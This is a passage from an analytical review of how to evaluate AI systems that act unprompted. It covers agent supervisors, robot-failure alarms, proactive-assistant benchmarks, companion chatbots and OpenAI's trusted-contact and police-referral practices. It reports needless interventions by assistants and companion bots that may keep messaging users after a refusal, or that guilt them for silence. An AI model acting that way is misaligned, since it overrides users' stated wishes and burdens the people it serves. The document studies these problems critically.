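In another part of the study, five models supervised live runs and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. Canale and Soulis included 25 runs that were going to succeed. One supervisor intervened in eight of them and the others in one to three. These needless interventions did no measurable damage, with average effects between 0 and +0.8 points. The supervisors may have had little chance to do damage, because Canale and Soulis had chosen runs that succeeded at least 80% of the time when replayed. The researchers also set a scoring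 penalty of five points for every intervention.

### Making sure the copy is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that a restored copy can match the original in every saved byte and still behave differently. In their test environment, tools sometimes failed at random. The computer determined these failures using a fixed sequence of numbers, but the saved copy didn't include the current position in that sequence, so the restored copy had different tool failures from the original.

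At a tool failure rate of 5%, restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 states, and at 20% in 20 of 24. Five copies of the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the divergence. Once the researchers also saved the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original.

The mistake matters most if engineers compare an interrupted copy with the recorded ending of the original run. If they restore both branches the same way, they can still compare them fairly, even if neither reproduces the original. The mistake may also matter less for final outcomes. In these tests, a fixed script replaced the agent and retried until its tools worked, so the final result never changed. Nobody measured whether the different tool failures would have changed what a real agent did.

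Engineers who use a model hosted by another company may be unable to replay a run exactly and have to rely on repeated runs instead. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to such a model, none of four repeats gave the same answer, whereas all 34 repeats did on servers they controlled.

### Alarms for simulated robots

The threshold rule leaves out the loss an intervention itself causes, which can decide whether an alarm is worth acting on. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) included this loss in a study of simulated robot arms, running 128,340 branches from saved states. They started with four branches per option at each state and added more, up to 16, where the result was close. As a check, they replayed 3,000 saved states without changing anything, and the robot's movements matched the original every time.

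In one analysis, an alarm stopped the robot and reset the scene. The researchers counted a reset as equivalent to ten typical successful attempts. A robot that fails has to reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the rest of the attempt, while a false alarm adds an unnecessary reset. On the main tests, the robots failed 11% to 14% of the time. Even if a detector spotted every failure at the start, its false alarms would outweigh the savings if they interrupted more than 2% to 3.3% of the attempts that would have succeeded.

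One real monitor caught 88% of failures but raised false alarms on 7.25% of successful attempts. Because its alarms came late, its false alarm rate would have had to be below about 1% for it to be worth using. No monitor clearly did better than never intervening on the main tests, and this one still did worse than never intervening when the researchers changed the penalty for a reset. On robots they had deliberately weakened, which failed more often, another monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests.

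It is misleading to call an alarm right or wrong without saying what the robot does in response. For one robot on the main tests, only 14 of 66 failed attempts had a saved state from which continuing had at least a 50% chance of success, on a cautious estimate. When the robot could also use a scripted move to back its arm away before trying again, the number rose to 34. The same script made recovery less likely for the weakened robots.

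### What nobody can copy

These robots existed only in a simulator. If a real arm drops a glass and breaks it, loading a saved file won't repair it. Software agents face the same limit when they work with live external systems. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services among the obstacles to rerunning an agent.

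Suppose an agent is about to email a supplier. Engineers can copy the agent and its files, but not the supplier. If both copies send their emails, the supplier gets two and may respond to the combination. If only one copy sends its email, the engineers have to provide a substitute reply for the other. Recorded replies work only while both copies send the same messages, but an intervention is meant to change what the agent does next. A test version of the supplier's system or a simulated user can provide new replies, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

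People are even harder to rerun, because nobody can restore a person's memory, mood and circumstances to what they were before a message arrived. Engineers could copy the assistant that noticed a cheaper television and see what it would do under different settings, but they could not copy its owner to find out whether the owner would have noticed the price anyway. Withholding some messages at random would show only how often owners in general notice by themselves.

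## Benchmarks, simulated users and people's own reports

Developers can't observe the television's owner both with and without help, but they still have to compare assistants before releasing one. They often use a benchmark, a fixed set of situations with an answer key that marks when an assistant should speak. A good key would depend on what happens to each person without help. Benchmark builders rarely know that, so they use a substitute, such as whether the person would accept an offer of help or soon looked for it.

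### Two answer keys

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, a benchmark built from recordings of people's computer use during coding, writing and daily life. At each of the 233 real events in its test set, the assistant either proposes a task or stays silent. In one event, the user switched to a code editor and did nothing there. An assistant offered to open a terminal, and the benchmark counted the offer as unwanted.

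To build the key, the researchers had nine language models propose tasks for each event and kept five. Three annotators accepted or rejected each proposal, rejecting all five if they saw nothing to help with. If a majority accepted at least one proposal, the event counted as a moment of need. The researchers then trained a reward model, a language model that predicts these judgments, and used it to score assistants. Its judgments matched the annotators' on about 92% of 120 test cases. GPT-4o would have been a poor substitute, since it accepted every unneeded offer in the same test.

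This key misses a need whenever all five proposals are bad. It also counts an accepted proposal as needed even if the user was about to do the task anyway. And because the annotators judged the offers afterwards, it doesn't record how disruptive an interruption would have been.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's behaviour instead of their opinions. Volunteers, mostly students, let a program take a screenshot of their computers every second for a month. The recordings cover more than 500 hours of work, divided into 28,528 events, each a stretch of time in one application. In 7,222 of these events (25.3%), the volunteer was using a language model, and the benchmark treats those as the moments when an assistant should have offered help.

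But these users got help on their own. An assistant that speaks a minute earlier gets full credit, though it only saves them the effort of asking. A student who struggles for an hour without thinking to ask a language model counts as not needing help, although an offer might have helped that student far more.

Researchers could use both sets of recordings to find out whether each person managed alone, which the answer keys don't show. No assistant was interrupting these people, so the recordings are like data from a hospital's silent mode. Researchers could check the next half hour of each recording or ask the user.

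### Why silence scores well

With a key in hand, evaluators usually report some of these measures:

precision = needed offers / all offers

recall = moments of need with an offer / all moments of need

accuracy = correct decisions / all decisions

false interventions per hour = unneeded offers / hours observed

Suppose an assistant decides once a minute during an eight-hour day, and its user needs help at 10 of those 480 moments.

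| Assistant | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks | Undefined | 0% | 97.9% | 0 |
| Makes 8 needed and 24 unneeded offers | 25% | 80% | 94.6% | 3 |
| Always speaks | 2.1% | 100% | 2.1% | 58.75 |

The silent assistant has the highest accuracy although it never helps. Accuracy also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the day. If the second assistant made the same 32 offers but decided every ten seconds, its accuracy would rise to 99.1%, but it would still interrupt its user needlessly three times an hour. Partly for this reason, the survey by Tang and colleagues recommends reporting the hourly rate of needless interruptions. It also recommends reporting how often users need help, and matching each moment of need with at most one offer so that repeating an offer earns no extra credit.

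An hourly rate still depends on which offers the key marks as unneeded. If the key marks every accepted offer as needed, the rate leaves out those that made no difference.

ProactiveBench shows how scoring by accuracy can favor a model that stays silent when help is needed. Claude 3 Sonnet caught 27% of needs and GPT-4o caught 98%, but Claude's accuracy was higher, at 52.4% against 49.8%. Both models are old, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on the model.

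*ProAgentBench* avoids the problem by testing models on about equal numbers of moments when users need help and similar moments when they don't. Among models without extra training, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most accurate, at 64.4%, with 81% recall and 61% precision. If it made errors at the same rates across the whole month, where only a quarter of events involved a language model, its precision would be about 34% and its accuracy 56%, and it would make up to 22 false interventions an hour. A model that never intervened would be 75% accurate. The projected figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 are probably too pessimistic, because the test deliberately uses moments that are hard to tell apart. Even so, 61% precision on a balanced test doesn't mean that users would need 61% of the offers.

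Another scoring choice in ProactiveBench makes extra offers look less intrusive. When an assistant could propose three tasks at once, the researchers counted the whole set as accepted if the reward model accepted any one of them. GPT-4o's share of rejected offers fell from 52% to 36%, even though its user would have had more to read.

### PRISM's rule for speaking

*PRISM* uses two predictions: the chance that the user needs help (p_need) and the chance that the user would accept an offer (p_accept). The designer also sets a cost for a false alarm, C_FA, and one for missed help, C_FN. The assistant speaks if

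p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

The rule comes from comparing the expected losses of speaking and staying silent. Speaking causes a loss of C_FA if the user rejects the offer, so its expected loss is (1 − p_accept) × C_FA. Staying silent causes a loss of C_FN if the user needed help and would have accepted it, so its expected loss is p_accept × p_need × C_FN. The assistant chooses the option with the smaller expected loss.

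Suppose missed help costs twice as much as a false alarm, and the assistant predicts a 60% chance that the user will accept.

| Chance of need | Threshold for acceptance | Expected cost of speaking | Expected cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 0.40 | 0.96 | Speak |
| 10% | 83% | 0.40 | 0.12 | Stay silent |

If the predicted acceptance is close to the threshold, usually within ten percentage points, the system reasons longer about the case before deciding. This happened in about 11% of cases.

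*PRISM*'s abstract reports that the method cut false alarms by 22.78%. The false-alarm rate here is the share of offers that the judges rejected. The detailed results show a larger fall, from 50.22% for the best earlier system to 22.94% for PRISM, which is 27.28 percentage points, or 54% in relative terms.

Much of that fall may come from a change of judge. Lu and colleagues published the earlier systems' scores using their reward model, whereas three language models judged PRISM by vote. Under that vote, even the model that PRISM started from had a false alarm rate of only 26.67% before any training, though it missed about a quarter of needs. DeepSeek-R1, the larger model from which PRISM learned, is a fairer comparison. PRISM's false alarm rate was 4.7 points lower than DeepSeek-R1's according to the language models and 3.8 points lower according to seven human volunteers.

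It is also unclear which rule produced these results. An appendix gives a different threshold for the same decision, p_need × C_FN / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN), and states that all reported results use it. The derivation inverts a fraction at one step, which would explain the difference. With the numbers in the table, this threshold is 62% when need is likely and 17% when it is unlikely, so the assistant would stay silent in the first case and speak in the second. The rule in the main text makes sense as decision theory, but the benchmark scores may not be evidence for it.

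The rule also penalizes an interruption only when the user rejects the offer. If every offer carries a direct penalty c, the numerator becomes C_FA + c. With c = 0.6, the threshold in the first row rises from 38% to 62%, so the assistant should stay silent.

### Does acceptance measure benefit?

Imagine two assistants that each make 100 offers to claim refunds.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
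| Offers accepted | 80 | 50 |
| User would have claimed the refund anyway | 70 | 10 |
| User would have missed the refund | 10 | 40 |

Assistant A looks better if we count acceptances, but B's users get four times as many refunds they would otherwise have missed. Tang and colleagues point out that an assistant can also raise its acceptance rate just by making "yes" the default.

Rejection is a poor measure of harm for similar reasons. A user may dismiss a security warning that would have prevented a serious loss. *PRISM* lists this as a danger of its own approach and calls for hard safety rules, so that critical warnings still appear when predicted acceptance is low.

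PRISM does better than a rule based only on acceptance because it also predicts need. When its developers fixed the predicted probability of need (p_need) at 1, precision fell from 77% to 46%. The labels for need came from language models that read a description of the event. The models could judge whether help looked useful, but they could not check whether the user would have managed without it.

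### Simulated users

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARE, a simulated phone on which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The user has to open apps and move from screen to screen, while the assistant can reach every app directly. The assistant watches and can propose a task, such as adding soap to a shopping list after a flatmate's text. If the user accepts, the assistant carries it out. The benchmark has 143 scenarios, and an assistant succeeds if the user's goals are met at the end.

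With GPT-5-mini simulating the user, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made proposals on 12.8% of turns, the user accepted 78.2% of them, and Claude succeeded in 42% of runs. GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals and succeeded in 37% of runs. Gemini 3 Flash matched Claude's success rate but made about 50% more proposals, and the user accepted 67% of them.

PARE also recorded cases where the user ignored a proposal and looked for more information, for example by opening an email after seeing only its subject line. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. These cases are a useful sign of bad timing that counting acceptances and rejections alone would miss.

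The results depend heavily on who plays the user. Nathani and colleagues repeated 50 scenarios with different models in that role.

| Model playing the user | Claude's proposals accepted | Claude's success | GPT-5's success | Gemini 3 Flash's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 79.8% | 45.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 80.0% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 44.5% |

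Nathani and colleagues conclude that the assistants' ranking stays the same. This is roughly true of the acceptance ranking, but Gemini moves from third to first in the success ranking when Qwen plays the user.

The simulated users also don't tire of the assistant as real people would. Each run lasts at most ten turns, and Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model fatigue, mood, or differences in how much people trust an assistant. They report how often an assistant makes proposals because too many could annoy people, but they don't measure the annoyance. They also compare assistants only with one another. Since a simulation can be restarted, they could run each scenario without an assistant to see which goals the user reaches alone, much as engineers do with software agents.

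Simulated users may also behave differently from people before an assistant interrupts them. *ProAgentBench* took the moments when its volunteers could have asked a language model for help and had another model decide when to ask. The volunteers asked in bursts with long gaps between them, but the model spread its requests far more evenly, so an assistant tuned on such a simulated user might learn the wrong timing.

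Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model annoyance directly. Their simulated user makes a series of decisions, always correctly in familiar situations and 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always right, but the user follows it only with a probability they call engagement. Advice on a decision that the user would have got right anyway lowers engagement:

new engagement = 0.7 × old engagement

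Advice that prevents a mistake raises it, and so does a mistake that the user makes without following any advice:

new engagement = old engagement + 0.3 × (1 − old engagement)

A user who starts fully engaged drops to 17% engagement after five needless pieces of advice. One useful piece then brings engagement back to 42%. In a run of 100 decisions, the user was right 77% of the time without advice, 85% with constant advice, and 91% with the best timing the model could find. The assistant did this by staying silent in familiar situations, so that the user was still listening when an unfamiliar one came up.

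The size of that advantage depends on the numbers the researchers chose. In further simulations with the standard settings, good timing beat constant advice by 3 percentage points. The gap was 6.1 points when engagement changed by a factor of 0.1 at each step instead of 0.3, and 1.5 points when it changed by a factor of 0.5. If the user got only 80% of familiar decisions right, constant advice was the best policy. Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested these assumptions on people.

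Some of the model's assumptions bias the results towards silence. For example, a user who makes a mistake after the assistant says nothing becomes more willing to listen, although a real person might conclude that the assistant is useless. The model also leaves out some harms, because a needless message counts only if it leads to a wrong decision later. Finally, users in the model know whether they would have been right without the advice, which real people often don't.

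Simulations are becoming more elaborate. *AutoBuddy* (2026), for instance, tests how well always-on agents find and carry out tasks in a simulated workplace. A more elaborate simulation can reveal more mistakes in an agent's work, but it doesn't show how quickly real people tire of the agent.

### An audit of 13 resources

In a September 2026 survey, Tang and colleagues graded 13 benchmarks and studies of assistants by how realistic they were, whether they compared different policies or conditions, and how long they followed people.

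| What the resource used | Number |
|---|---|
| Constructed cases | 4 |
| Replays of recorded events | 4 |
| Simulated interaction | 3 |
| A short study with people | 1 |
| Real use over a longer period | 1 |

Eleven of the 13 measured no outcomes in people. The other two measured outcomes only within a session, so none followed individual people over the long term. Only three made a planned comparison, and two of those were simulations.

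The most realistic study, SCALA, put an assistant in classrooms with 1,508 students for a semester. The 2,608 sessions were anonymous, so nobody could check whether heavier users of the assistant learned more or later stopped using it. The study also had no comparison group.

The survey's authors chose these 13 as representative examples, so the counts don't describe the whole field. Three of these authors also worked on ProAgentBench, which their audit lists as having no human outcomes. The audit covers assistants for tasks such as office work, coding and teaching. Researchers know how to follow individual people for weeks or months, as they did in the trials of phone prompts, so the gap is in research on these newer assistants.

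### What people can report

People can describe harms that a log doesn't record, such as feeling watched or losing their train of thought. Researchers can collect these reports in several ways, each with its own weaknesses.

In a vignette experiment, people read a short description of an assistant and say how they would react. Researchers can randomly assign some readers a description of an assistant that helps without being asked, and others a description of one that gives the same help on request. In 2025, researchers used vignettes to study whether unrequested help threatens people's sense of self, which would be a direct harm.

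Random assignment makes the comparison between the two descriptions fair. But someone reading a vignette isn't in the middle of other work, and imagining one offer can't show how a person would feel after a hundred real ones. People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions.

In a user study, people try a working system. ProMemAssist, which Tang and colleagues include in their audit, estimates how much a person is holding in mind and times its messages accordingly. Twelve people did four tasks with it in sessions of about an hour, and each person tried every condition. The researchers recorded the messages, people's reactions to them, and ratings of burden.

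Comparing each person with themselves makes good use of a small group, but a study of 12 people can detect only large differences. If the difference between two conditions typically varied by one point from person to person, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.9 points. An hour is also too short to show whether people would mute the assistant after a month.

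For companion chatbots, the contact itself may be what the user wants. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of 12 open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Both kinds can wake on a timer and decide whether to send a message. Assistants mostly use this to continue a task, while companions more often contact the user for the sake of the relationship. A companion might write a diary entry about waiting for its user and then send a message because the user has been quiet.

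An evaluator can't judge such a message by task success, because the relevant outcome might be the person's mood that evening, their sleep, or how much they see their friends. One of these can improve while another gets worse. If the evaluator counts replies as success, a companion that makes people feel guilty for being silent could score very well.

The code shows whether a user's request for silence is enforced. In some projects, the program itself blocks further messages after a refusal. In others, a written instruction tells the language model to respect the refusal, and the model may or may not follow it. Two companions can sound alike in conversation but treat "don't message me" differently. Feng and colleagues didn't run the programs, so they can't say how often users still get messages after refusing them.

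They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom regarded theirs as romantic partners. The women knew they had set the timers themselves, but still felt the companion chose whether to write. Some of them added firm limits only after something had gone wrong. These interviews are good evidence that unprompted contact can matter a great deal to someone, but they can't show how common that is, because the researchers looked for people who had built a companion and kept up a relationship with it. Someone who disliked the messages and deleted the program after two days would not have been in the study.

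Self-reports are least reliable about what would have happened if the AI had not acted. The owner of the television can say whether the message was annoying, but can only guess whether they would have noticed the lower price themselves. They may say yes out of pride or no out of gratitude.

A developer can test such answers by withholding some messages at random. Suppose 60 of 100 owners who got a message say they would have noticed the price in time, but only 30 of 100 similar owners who got no message actually did. The best estimate is then about 30 needless messages out of 100, half as many as the owners' answers suggest.

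## Case reports: chatbots that contact family or police

A developer could randomly withhold messages about cheaper televisions to test their effect, but few people would accept randomly withholding warnings to family or police when a user seems about to attempt suicide or kill somebody. The evidence on these warnings therefore consists mostly of individual cases and any figures the companies publish.

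### How ChatGPT's trusted contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name someone the company may notify if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user adds one adult in the settings, and the feature turns on only if that person accepts the invitation within a week.

Automated systems then monitor the user's conversations. If they detect a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers read the exchange, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the user's name, a notice that suicide came up in a worrying way, and a request to get in touch, but nothing the user wrote.

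OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that a conversation goes to the reviewers only if the user has received the warning. The warning is also an action, because a user who sees it may phone the friend, stop typing about suicide, or remove the contact (which, according to OpenAI's set-up instructions, sends the friend a notice). Comparing flagged users whose friends got a message with those whose friends didn't would show, at best, the message's effect beyond that of the warning.

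Leaving the conversation out of the message protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for the contact to judge how urgent the danger is. Suppose a user asks for help with a dark short story, then goes to the cinema with their phone off. The friend who is their trusted contact gets the message, calls twice and gets no answer. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests trying another way to reach the user, considering whether another trusted person could check on them, and calling emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The friend calls the user's sister, who calls an ambulance. Everyone has acted sensibly, but OpenAI's log contains only the message to the friend.

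Many users may not know that the feature exists. A reporter for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) asked an editor and several other users, none of whom had seen a notice about it. A colleague opened a new account and saw no mention of it either. When the colleague asked about it by voice, the chatbot first suggested that they were thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that in typed conversations the chatbot "may" suggest it to somebody in distress.

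Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, thought people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts might be reluctant to sign up. If she's right, the feature will mostly cover people who already confide in somebody, and a message to their friends will often add little.

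### When OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes its system for handling threats against other people, which users don't enrol in. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff assess it in context. They pass a small share of cases on for deeper investigation with structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. It may also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

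OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. The April post also mentions police only for danger to others. But a trusted contact who follows OpenAI's guidance may call emergency services, so a conversation about suicide can still lead to a police visit.

### Which figures OpenAI has published

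On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the disclosure included little information beyond that number.

| Figure | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|
| Referrals to police, July to September 2026 | Over 200 |
| Countries, agencies and kinds of threat | Not in the October post |
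| Arrests or charges that followed | Not in the October post |
| Users with a trusted contact | "Good adoption", but no number |
| Messages sent to trusted contacts | No number in its pages on the feature |
| Messages later judged mistaken | No number in its pages on the feature |

OpenAI publishes more about requests it receives from police than about its own referrals to them. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and one disclosure of data in response. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 more requests for the first half of 2026. A similar table for referrals could give the number made, the number police acted on and the number they judged unfounded.

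OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that the announcement doesn't list the measures the report will contain.

### Two cases in which OpenAI contacted nobody

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had spent months describing her distress to a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her parents and best friend didn't know how bad things were, and her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. ChatGPT had suggested a crisis line, but it is unclear whether she called.

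The case for contact here is about as strong as any. Doctors already suspected what many of the sepsis alerts discussed earlier reported, whereas Rottenberg's parents would have learned something new from a message. Still, nobody can say that the message would have saved her. Trusted Contact didn't exist yet, and a person who hid her thoughts from everyone she knew might not have enrolled, or might have stopped confiding in the chatbot once she learned that it could alert somebody. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people, so she asks instead what would have happened without the chatbot at all.

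The other case is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. oracore.dev's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* is an opinion piece that relies on CBS News for its facts. By its account, OpenAI flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in 2025 and banned it, but didn't tell police because it judged that the case didn't meet its standard for referral. After the shooting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the community for not reporting the account. The piece concludes that OpenAI should report credible signs of violence sooner.

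On those facts, OpenAI's standard for contacting police missed an attacker. But we can't tell how much harm a lower standard would do without knowing how many other banned accounts looked just as alarming and what their owners went on to do. If there were 1,000 such accounts and only one owner attacked anyone, then under a standard low enough to catch the attacker, OpenAI would also have sent police the names of 999 people who attacked nobody. Police would then have had to identify the attacker among them and find lawful grounds to act.

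### Two arrests after a referral

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. According to Rijo, it linked to two news reports as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom investigators accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and on his release he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

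If he would have hurt nobody, the referral took away 54 days of his freedom and separated him from his child. If he would have carried out the plan, it may have saved the boy's life. Custody prevents us from observing which is true, as detention does in Koch and Imai's bail example. Even an acquittal wouldn't settle the question, because courts rule only on what people have already done.

A Florida case is better documented. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), drawing on USA Today's reporting, describes a 25-year-old who told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. When officers checked on the woman, she described repeated unwanted calls and texts and had kept screenshots of many, some of them threatening. He pleaded guilty to three felonies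 and got eight years' probation with no prison term.

The woman's evidence shows that the danger signal was correct, at least about the harassment. It is much less clear whether he would have killed her. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that his lawyer said he owned none. The same article dates his threats to March. If he set his deadline then, it had passed weeks before his arrest, which is weak evidence that he wouldn't have acted. The referral could still have been worthwhile just for stopping the harassment, so whether it was right depends on which outcome the evaluator chooses.

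In both cases, investigators reportedly got only the user's side of the conversation. The Brazilian man's lawyer complained about this, and an officer who read the Florida messages noted it too. Without the chatbot's replies, it is harder to tell whether the user was planning a crime, playing a role or answering a leading question.

### Why public cases favour more contact

When a chatbot contacts family or police about a person who was never going to do anything, that person can't prove the contact was needless. If they come to no harm afterwards, the company can count the case as a success. A failure to act can leave more evidence of the error, including a death, a grieving family and a saved conversation.

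Companies face pressure over the cases that people can see. NPR reports that families have sued several AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (ABC News, 2026) reports that several US states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 as part of an investigation into its users' safety. Companies also face pressure not to intervene. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that people were furious when OpenAI first said it might report users to police. But they were angry about a policy of scanning conversations, which is harder to campaign on than a death.

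Some of the hidden cases support contacting someone. Rottenberg's conversations came to light only because her best friend asked to see her laptop months after she died, and other families may never look. Rescues are also hard to see, because somebody whose friend called at the right moment has little reason to tell a reporter and may not know that the call made a difference. News stories will therefore tend to undercount rescues and needless contacts, and may undercount missed actions too. But there are probably far more needless contacts than rescues or missed actions.

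### The base rate

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are in imminent danger. A monitor flags 90% of those in danger (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of the people who aren't in danger, but those people outnumber the people in danger by 9,999 to 1.

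Suppose the company contacts somebody about every flag, and half of the missed cases reach the news but only one needless contact in 10,000 does. On average, the public hears about five misses and one needless contact. If the company lowers its threshold so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity falls to 98%, it makes five more correct contacts and 9,999 more needless ones. The public then hears about 2.5 misses and two needless contacts. Reported errors fall from six to 4.5, so the company seems to have improved.

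Human review helps a lot. If reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the needless ones, the company makes 81 correct contacts and about 500 needless ones, so 14% of its contacts are correct. For half to be correct, reviewers would have to reject more than 99% of the needless flags. That is difficult because they read the same words that misled the monitor, and a person who writes "I can't do this any more" about a job may look much like a person at risk.

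A correct contact doesn't necessarily save the person either. If contact saves one in five of the 81, that makes about 16 rescues, or one for every 36 contacts. The harms would offset the rescues if about 3% of the 500 needless contacts led to something equally bad, such as a death during a police visit. That rate seems implausibly high for a friend's phone call. It seems less implausible if less extreme harms, such as losing a job or custody of a child, are included and several of them count as equal to one death.

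Real numbers are even more lopsided. According to OpenAI data cited by NPR, 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, about 1.35 million of 900 million. If users die by suicide at roughly the world average rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 1,600 die each week. There would then be more than 800 people with such conversations for every death, even if everyone who died had had one. Many of those people are in distress and might welcome a call from a friend, so a contact that prevents no death can still do good, but an evaluator would have to measure that benefit separately.

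Police referrals are too rare for specificity to be a meaningful measure of their accuracy. With 900 million users, 200 referrals in a quarter is one for every 4.5 million people. Even if every referral were needless, more than 99.9999% of OpenAI's harmless users would not have been referred. The share of referrals that were justified would be far more informative.

### What a company could measure without withholding help

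The simplest step is for the company to follow up on every case in which it contacts someone about a user. A month later, it could ask the user and the friend it contacted whether they spoke, whether anybody called emergency services, and whether the contact helped or did damage. This would reveal direct harms that logs don't record, including fear, a broken friendship or a decision never to confide in a chatbot again. But the people who were hurt may be the least likely to answer. If 60 of 100 people reply and six report serious harm, the true number could be anywhere from six to 46.

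The company would be unlikely to find missed cases by having experts read a plain random sample of the conversations that the monitor didn't flag. In the example above, only ten of the 989,911 unflagged users are in danger, so a sample of 10,000 conversations would include one from any of the ten only about a tenth of the time.

Sampling more heavily just below the threshold works better. Suppose eight of the ten missed users are among the 20,000 with the highest unflagged scores. Experts who read 5,000 of those at random should find about two, and each stands for four, which correctly gives eight. If they then read another 5,000 from the other 970,000 users and find nobody in danger, that result would still be compatible with nearly 600 missed cases in that group, so the audit can't show that the monitor misses very few people. The audit also requires strangers to read the private conversations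 of thousands of people who have done nothing unusual, though the experts can help anyone they find in danger.

Neither method shows whether contact works. Users without a trusted contact provide a kind of silent mode, but comparing them with users who have one would be misleading, because those who enrol probably have closer friends and are more willing to accept help.

The company could instead randomise invitations to enrol. At present the chatbot "may" suggest the feature to somebody in distress. If chance decided who saw the suggestion first, and everyone else saw it a few months later, the company could compare the two groups in the meantime. Nobody would lose access to the feature or to crisis lines. Then

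effect of enrolling = difference in outcomes between the groups / difference in enrolment

Suppose that 11% of invited users enrol, compared with 1% of uninvited users, and that 1.95% of invited users harm themselves within three months, compared with 2.00% of uninvited users. Enrolling then reduces self-harm by 0.05 / 0.10, or half a percentage point. This estimate applies only to people who enrol because they were invited, and it assumes that the invitation affects self-harm only through enrolment. The invitation might also have a direct effect, for instance by reminding people that somebody may read what they type. Even then, the difference in self-harm between the two groups would be a fair measure of what invitations do. The trial of outreach to people with suicidal thoughts used this comparison and found that a well-meant offer did harm.

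Detecting a difference that small would take about 1.25 million people in each group, by the earlier formula for rare harms. A trial on a chatbot with 900 million users could reach that number within weeks. Finding out who had harmed themselves would be much harder, because it would take health records or honest answers from most participants.

Companies can also compare gentler responses with stronger ones. When two reviewers disagree about whether to notify a friend, the company could randomly choose between sending the message and offering the user a live conversation with a trained counsellor, so that both groups get help. If they do equally well, messaging the friend had no added benefit, and the company could stop doing it in such borderline cases to protect users' privacy. The comparison wouldn't show whether either response was better than leaving the user alone.

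Police referrals are too serious to assign at random, but OpenAI could still ask each police force what it found and whether anyone was hurt during the visit. A finding of "no threat" would not prove that the referral was needless, since the visit itself may have changed the person's mind. But if most referrals ended that way, two arrests would be weak justification for a lower threshold.
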